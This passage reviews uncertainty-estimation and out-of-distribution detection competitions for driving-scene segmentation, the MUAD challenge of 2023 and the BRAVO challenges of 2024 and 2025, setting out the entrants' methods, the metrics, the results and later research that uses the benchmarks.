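The runner-up team, also from Xidian University, used a simpler method, training three kinds of network with simulated rain, snow and fog. Combining the networks' predictions gave disappointing results, so the team averaged several results from the same network instead. The fifth-placed team, from the Autonomous University of Madrid, trained two models with deliberate biases towards different classes. If each model gave a pixel its own favoured class, the team treated the pixel as OOD. Both models should recognize a real car, but each should choose its favoured class when an object fits no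 known class.

### Energy scores and dropout ensembles

Zhitong Gao and Xuming He of ShanghaiTech University came seventh without retraining a network. They took a ready-made DeepLab v3+ model from the organizers and changed how it processed test images. Instead of ordinary confidence they used the energy score:

E = log Σ exp(η_c)

Here η_c is the network's raw number for class c. Suppose three classes have raw numbers of 10, 2 and 1 at a pixel of clean asphalt, and 3, −5 and −6 at a pixel of the mattress. The gaps between the numbers are the same, so ordinary confidence is 99.95% at both pixels, but the energy scores are about 10 and 3. The lower score at the mattress pixel shows that there is little evidence for any class, which ordinary confidence does not measure.

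Bad weather can also change the raw numbers, so Gao and He first adjusted the network's batch normalization layers. These layers rescale internal signals using the average and spread recorded during training. For each test image, the method mixes the recorded average μ_r with the image's own average μ(x):

μ̂ = α μ(x) + (1 − α) μ_r

It mixes the spread in the same way. The weight α grows with the difference between the image's signals and those from training, so a foggy image causes a larger adjustment than a clear one. The entry reached an AUROC of 0.8393 and an mIoU of 0.4599, both well above the baseline. Yu and colleagues did not report results for each change separately, but the rise in mIoU must come from the adjusted layers because the energy score does not affect which class the network chooses.

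The eighth-placed team, Quentin Bouniot and Hossein Moghaddam of Télécom Paris, did test its components one at a time, starting from the baseline.

| Method | AUROC | ECE | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7337 | 0.2880 | 0.3690 |
| Separately trained networks | 0.7399 | 0.2521 | 0.3764 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.7794 | 0.1380 | 0.4358 |
| Dropout ensemble | 0.8195 | 0.1093 | 0.4547 |
| Dropout ensemble, temperature scaling | 0.8219 | 0.1005 | 0.4544 |
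| Dropout ensemble, polynomial scaling | 0.8356 | 0.0942 | 0.4558 |

A dropout ensemble applies Monte Carlo dropout to each of several separately trained networks. Separate training alone added 0.006 to the AUROC and dropout alone added 0.046. Together they added 0.086, more than the sum of the two. The remaining gain came from recalibration. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw outputs by one constant, chosen to minimize the ECE, while the team's polynomial version uses a cubic function with three constants.

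The weak result for separately trained networks is surprising, because such ensembles are usually hard to beat. The MUAD paper suggests that weather is the reason. With DeepLab v3+, the ensemble detected OOD objects better than dropout in clear weather (AUROC 0.87 against 0.84) but worse in heavy weather (0.61 against 0.69). Networks all trained on clear images may well make similar mistakes in a snowstorm.

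### From rendered streets to real ones

Franchi and colleagues argue that synthetic images are valuable because dangerous events are rare and hard to photograph. Rendering also avoids privacy problems and lets researchers control the amount of rain or fog. They report that uncertainty methods ranked similarly on MUAD and on real data, a result they call encouraging.

Their transfer experiment is less encouraging. A network trained on MUAD had an mIoU of only 16.71% on the real photographs of Cityscapes, compared with 76.84% for one trained on Cityscapes itself. Matching the colours of the MUAD images to those of Cityscapes raised the result to 32.12%, still less than half the score of the Cityscapes-trained network. MUAD is clearly no substitute for real training images, but a test dataset can be useful without looking fully real if it ranks models correctly.

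Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, examined this second use with 40 networks trained on Cityscapes. They used an image generator to create rain, snow, fog and night scenes, then compared each network's mIoU on these images with its mIoU on real ones. The correlations were between 0.77 and 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement. For unfamiliar objects, correlations between synthetic and real detection scores were around 0.8 with the 656 images selected as most realistic, and somewhat lower with all 23,040. This supports synthetic testing in general, though their images came from a different process than MUAD's. A high correlation also helps identify which model is likely to do better, but it doesn't show how often that model will miss an unfamiliar object, such as a mattress, on a real road.

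The competition gave entrants advantages that the designers of a real car would lack. Teams knew from UNCV2023's *MUAD Uncertainty Estimation for Semantic Segmentation Challenge* that the test images would include rain, fog and snow, so they could simulate those conditions. The runner-up team studied the test images before choosing its simulated weather. Teams could also submit repeatedly and adjust their methods to the same hidden labels that decided the final ranking. The scores therefore probably overstate how well the methods would handle conditions that nobody has anticipated.

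In their conclusion, Yu and colleagues called the methods a "bag of tricks" and left how they reinforce or hinder one another to future research. The description is fair, since the winning entry combined extra training data, simulated weather, three networks and region smoothing, and the report has no breakdown of what each contributed. The Télécom Paris experiment is more useful for engineers because they can see which parts are worth the computing time.

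### MUAD since 2023

Researchers still use MUAD, but mostly in easier settings than the competition's. Lafage and colleagues tested several methods on the clear-weather images with UNet, an older and simpler network. An ensemble of four networks had the best mIoU, 74.93%, and the best AUROC, 0.84. BatchEnsemble, which needs fewer computing resources because its networks share most of their weights, had the lowest false positive rate but also the lowest mIoU. These figures are not comparable with those of 2023, when bad weather made both tasks harder. The top three on the competition's CodaLab leaderboard were still the same in February 2026.

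In *Energy-Aware NECO*, Zhang, Huang and Cao (2026) used a small version of MUAD that largely avoids severe weather. They combined the energy score with a version of NECO, a method Franchi co-developed that measures how much of the network's internal description of a pixel lies along the main directions in which familiar pixels vary. The combination needs only one run of one network and had an AUROC of 0.8539, against 0.8124 for an ensemble. However, when both methods had to catch 98% of OOD pixels, the ensemble raised fewer false alarms, so it could be the better choice for a car that must detect nearly every obstacle.

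## The BRAVO competitions of 2024 and 2025

In 2024 valeo.ai took over the competition and UNCV began hosting it. BRAVO tests how reliably semantic segmentation models handle bad weather, degraded images and unfamiliar objects. Tuan-Hung Vu, Eduardo Valle and Andrei Bursuc of valeo.ai organized it and wrote the 2024 report with the entrants. Franchi helped organize the workshop in 2025 but is not among the 2024 report's 19 authors, so the credit for BRAVO belongs to valeo.ai.

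UNCV's announcements make this division of work unclear. On the competition's page, UNCV Workshop's *BRAVO Challenge* (2024), the organizers wrote "we are organizing a challenge". Pilzer wrote in the 2025 call that the workshop "will run" BRAVO, and the call includes a leftover line on where to download MUAD. According to Vu and colleagues, BRAVO was an initiative of ELSA, an EU-funded research network on secure and safe AI.

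### Test images and tracks

The benchmark has six subsets. Two contain real photographs, and four contain altered versions of Cityscapes validation images.

| Subset | Images | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Real | Fog, night, rain and snow |
| SMIYC (SegmentMeIfYouCan) | Real | Objects rarely seen on roads |
| Synrain | 500 altered | Raindrops on the lens |
| Synobjs | 656 altered | Unfamiliar objects of 26 kinds |
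| Synflare | 308 altered | Light flares |
| Out-of-context | 329 altered | Random backgrounds |

The random backgrounds test whether a model relies on misleading associations. A model that recognizes cars partly by the asphalt beneath them will do worse when something else replaces the asphalt. The 656 images with added objects appear to be the ones that Loiseau, Vu and colleagues selected as most realistic in 2023.

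The results partly show whether scores on the altered images match scores on real ones. Across submissions, scores on Synrain correlated with scores on real rain at 0.80, and scores on Synobjs correlated with scores on SMIYC at 0.69. But Synrain scores correlated more strongly with scores on real fog, at 0.88, so Synrain seems to measure how well a model performs in poor visibility generally, not just in rain. SMIYC scores had almost no correlation with scores in fog, rain or snow, so testing a model only in bad weather would reveal little about how it handles unexpected objects on the road.

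In the first track, entrants could train only on Cityscapes. In the second, they could choose from seven driving datasets, five real and two computer-generated. The rules banned using generative models to make extra training images, so entrants could not copy the method that had produced the unfamiliar objects in Synobjs. Entrants also had to describe their methods and make their models available. As in 2023, they submitted a class map and a confidence map for each image.

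### The BRAVO Index

The organizers replaced the single-metric ranking of 2023 with the BRAVO Index, which combines a semantic score and an OOD score. The semantic score covers familiar pixels, except those hidden by an unfamiliar object or the brightest part of a flare. It combines mIoU, ECE and four metrics of how well confidence separates right labels from wrong ones. The OOD score combines three metrics of how well low confidence identifies unfamiliar objects.

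Both scores are harmonic means, and so is the index. For a semantic score S and an OOD score O,

BRAVO Index = 2 × S × O / (S + O)

The winning entry had a semantic score of 69.8 and an OOD score of 88.1, so its index was 2 × 69.8 × 88.1 / 157.9, or 77.9. This is only about a point below their plain average, because the scores are fairly close.

The formula matters more when an entry's two scores are far apart. PhyFea, from the University of Bologna and ETH Zurich, penalizes physically implausible label maps during training. It scored 66.3 on the semantic part and 22.5 on OOD detection. The organizers' RbA baseline, which looks for pixels that don't fit any class, scored 27.7 and 59.2. PhyFea is slightly ahead on a plain average, 44.4 to 43.5, but behind on the index, 33.6 to 37.7. This is a sensible result for a safety test, since labeling cars and pavements well doesn't make up for missing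 an unexpected object such as a mattress.

AUPR-Error, one of the six semantic metrics, measures how well low confidence picks out wrong labels, and it is easier to score well on when wrong labels are common. Random confidence scores give an AUPR-Error of about 5% if 5% of a model's labels are wrong, and about 30% if 30% are wrong. A less accurate model's gain on this metric can therefore offset its loss on mIoU.

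Two versions of PixOOD, the entry from the Czech Technical University in Prague, may show the effect. The less accurate version, with an mIoU of 43.2 against 69.3, had the higher semantic score (58.7 against 46.1) and the higher AUPR-Error (58.5 against 23.5). Part of its advantage was real, because it also had the better AUROC, which does not depend on how common errors are.

### Results in 2024

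Vu and colleagues received nearly 100 submissions, but their results tables cover only five teams, two of which entered both tracks.

| Track | Entry | Team | Semantic | OOD | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes only | DINOv2-OOD | Eindhoven | 69.8 | 88.1 | 77.9 |
| Cityscapes only | PixOOD | Prague | 58.7 | 64.0 | 61.2 |
| Cityscapes only | Ensemble | McGill | 64.3 | 58.2 | 61.1 |
| Cityscapes only | PhyFea | Bologna and ETH Zurich | 66.3 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
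| Several datasets | InternImage-OOD | Chinese Academy of Sciences and Objecteye | 69.3 | 57.1 | 62.6 |
| Several datasets | PixOOD | Prague | 52.3 | 72.7 | 60.8 |
| Several datasets | Ensemble | McGill | 64.5 | 54.0 | 58.8 |

*First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman, 2024) describes the winning method. The team started from DINOv2, a vision foundation model pre-trained on a vast collection of images without human labels. Foundation models are large models trained on broad data that others can adapt to particular tasks. DINOv2 divides an image into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each. The team added a linear decoder, a single layer that uses weighted sums to turn each list into one raw number per class. They then trained the whole network for 40 passes over Cityscapes, using two graphics cards.

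The winners used the ordinary confidence score, which can be as high as 97% for "road" where the image shows a mattress. They used no special uncertainty method, such as an ensemble, dropout or an energy score. They did not show that these methods are useless, and they suggested that others test them on top of foundation models.

The choice of pre-training made a large difference. The team compared the smallest version of DINOv2 with a network of the same design pre-trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. With the same decoder and Cityscapes training, the DINOv2 version had an index of 69.9, against 54.1 for the other network. The gap was mostly in the OOD score, 70.6 against 47.6. The ImageNet network had the lower ECE, 1.7% against 2.5%, so calibration does not explain the gap.

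The pre-training images probably included many objects that counted as unfamiliar in the test, so "unfamiliar" here means absent from the 19 labelled Cityscapes classes. The 2023 winners had a similar advantage with trains and bicycles. This makes the competition a weaker test of how a model handles something entirely new, but the result is no less useful to a carmaker, which would also want its model trained on as wide a range of images as possible.

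Two versions of PixOOD also used DINOv2 but did not score highly, with indices of 53.5 and 59.4. The winners fine-tuned all of DINOv2's weights on Cityscapes, while the Prague team seems to have trained only a new output stage, but the two teams also used different confidence scores.

The organizers, Vu and colleagues, give the winning margin as 16.7 points because they compared the winner with the best PixOOD version in their table, which scored 61.2. The winners, Kerssies and colleagues, give it as 10.1 because they compared their entry with PixOOD YOLO, which scored 67.8 and is not in that table.

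PixOOD YOLO's scores are identical to those of one PixOOD version on the two subsets with unfamiliar objects, and to those of another version on the other four. The entrant seems to have chosen a model for each subset, which wouldn't work in a car because the kind of difficulty isn't known in advance. If so, that is a reason to leave PixOOD YOLO out, and 16.7 points is the fairer margin between single systems.

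Across all submissions, the semantic and OOD scores were uncorrelated (R = −0.05). The winner's lead came almost entirely from OOD detection. HMSA, a network that the McGill team tested on its own, had a semantic score of 70.6, slightly higher than the winner's, but an OOD score of 24.2. Because teams submitted several versions of the same system, the correlation is only a rough guide to models in general, but it supports reporting the two scores separately.

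### What changed with a different decoder

The clearest evidence that a more accurate model is not always more reliable comes from a comparison within the winning team's work. The team combined the largest version of DINOv2 with either its linear decoder or Mask2Former, the more complex design that the 2023 winners had used.

| Metric | Linear decoder | Mask2Former |
|---|---|---|
| mIoU | 77.6 | 78.2 |
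| ECE (lower is better) | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Wrong labels accepted when accepting 95% of right ones | 37.6 | 63.6 |
| Semantic score | 70.0 | 49.7 |
| Familiar pixels flagged when catching 95% of unfamiliar ones | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| OOD score | 83.4 | 92.1 |
| BRAVO Index | 76.1 | 64.5 |

Mask2Former had the best mIoU and OOD score in the track, but its index was only 64.5 because its confidence did not reliably indicate whether it had labelled familiar pixels correctly. An engineer comparing the entries by mIoU alone would have chosen it and missed this weakness.

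The way the two decoders compute confidence may explain the difference in OOD detection. Mask2Former gives each of its proposed regions, or masks, a score for every class and a score for how strongly each pixel belongs to it. The confidence in class c at a pixel is

P_c = Σ (mask score at the pixel × mask's score for class c)

Suppose a mask scores 99% for "road", but a mattress pixel scores only 10% for belonging to that mask. If no other mask claims the pixel, the confidence in "road" is 0.10 × 0.99, or about 10%. The linear decoder's class scores for a pixel must add up to 100%, so they cannot all fall at once. Kerssies and colleagues offer a similar explanation but leave Mask2Former's poor confidence on familiar pixels as an open question.

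Mask2Former might be the better choice for a system that only detects obstacles. When set to catch 95% of unfamiliar pixels, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of familiar ones, compared with 12.9% for the winning entry. The index weights both scores equally, which is reasonable for a competition but may not suit a particular car.

In the winning entry, reducing the patches from 16 × 16 to 8 × 8 pixels raised the OOD score from 84.8 to 88.1 and the mIoU from 75.9 to 76.7, but lowered the semantic score from 70.8 to 69.8. The largest DINOv2 model had a lower index than the second largest.

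### Did more training data help?

Vu and colleagues wrote that the "most surprising collective finding" was that training on several datasets did not improve the results. The best entry in the multi-dataset track scored 62.6, more than 15 points below the winner of the Cityscapes track. But the two entries came from different teams and used different networks, decoders and ways of computing confidence. The Eindhoven team did not appear in the multi-dataset track, so there is no result for its model with more data. The InternImage team used only two of the seven permitted datasets, citing lack of time.

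The two teams that entered both tracks provide a closer comparison. The Prague team submitted the same version of PixOOD to each, adding a third of the BDD100K driving dataset in the second. Its index rose from 59.4 to 60.8 and its semantic score from 46.1 to 52.3, while its OOD score fell from 83.5 to 72.7. The team also trained on smaller sections of each image, so the added data was not the only change.

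The McGill team trained one HMSA network on each of the seven datasets and averaged their predictions. This gave an index of 40.6, compared with 36.0 for a single HMSA network trained on Cityscapes. Adding two Mask2Former networks raised the index to 58.8, so a different type of network helped far more than extra datasets. Extra datasets were not enough to win the competition, but they may still be useful. A proper test would train the same model in the same way on one dataset and then on several.

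### The competition in 2025 and 2026

For 2025, the organizers planned a third track in which entrants would train only on computer-generated images. The track addresses the poor transfer from rendered to real streets that Franchi and colleagues had found with MUAD. According to UNCV Workshop's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025), the submission server opened on 1 May and the first deadline was 6 June, five days before the workshop. The organizers also planned a second deadline and a conclusion at ICCV later that year.

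It is unclear how much of this plan they carried out. They had promised the top teams a dedicated session at UNCV on 11 June. The posted programme for that day lists no BRAVO session, though one may still have taken place. They never replaced "TBD" with a date for the second deadline or for the joint paper, and they do not appear to have published a 2025 ranking. UNCV announced no competition on its website for the 2026 edition.

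### Later use of the benchmark

Researchers have continued to use BRAVO's images, though mostly without the index. The Eindhoven group returned to them in *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model* (Kerssies, Cavagnero and colleagues, 2025), which presents EoMT, a model that removes most of the separate decoder and uses the foundation model itself to predict masks. After training on Cityscapes, EoMT had an mIoU of 77.2 on BRAVO, compared with 78.0 for a DINOv2 model with a full Mask2Former decoder and 69.4 for Mask2Former on Swin-L, a network without foundation-model pre-training. On ordinary Cityscapes images the three were within about a point of each other, so testing only on those images would have missed most of the difference. EoMT also processed 25 images a second, compared with 7 for the DINOv2 model with the full decoder.

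EoMT's larger advantage was in detecting unfamiliar objects. The supplement to *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model* (2025) reports an area under the precision-recall curve on BRAVO of 89.7 for EoMT, against 68.7 for the full DINOv2 and Mask2Former model. The highest score among the team's 2024 models was 84.1. The group did not publish a BRAVO Index for EoMT, so 77.9 appears to remain the highest published index.

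Smith and Ferrie, the McGill entrants, cited BRAVO as a reason to study foundation models more carefully. *U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) kept a Mask2Former decoder and changed one factor at a time, which BRAVO's two tracks had not done. It found that ensembles can bring significant improvements under the right conditions, while a single network is adequate for some uses.

Smith and Ferrie did not find that DINOv2 dominated as it had at BRAVO. In the supplement to *U-SEG* (2026), their DINOv2 model had an mIoU of 75.2 on Cityscapes, below the 77.4 of ResNet50, a much older type of network. They attribute this to Cityscapes' lack of variety, since a smaller DINOv2 model easily beat ResNet50 on a more diverse dataset. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Eindhoven group reached 84.5 on Cityscapes with a larger DINOv2 model and Mask2Former. It seems more likely that DINOv2 is hard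 to train well in some set-ups than that BRAVO's winners were wrong.

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, used Synobjs, Synrain and Synflare for a different task, monitoring whole images instead of individual pixels. A foundation model summarizes the training images as lists of numbers, and a statistical model learns which lists are typical. The monitor can then flag unusual scenes without access to the internals of the car's segmentation network. It outperformed existing detection methods across their driving datasets.

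In *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy*, Landgraf, Hillemann and Ulrich (2025) proposed a scoring method closely resembling BRAVO's, using a harmonic mean of accuracy, calibration and the quality of uncertainty estimates. They applied it to models that learn partly from unlabelled images and found that these models often gain accuracy but lose reliability. They may well have chosen the harmonic mean independently, since it is a common way to prevent one strong result from hiding a weak one.
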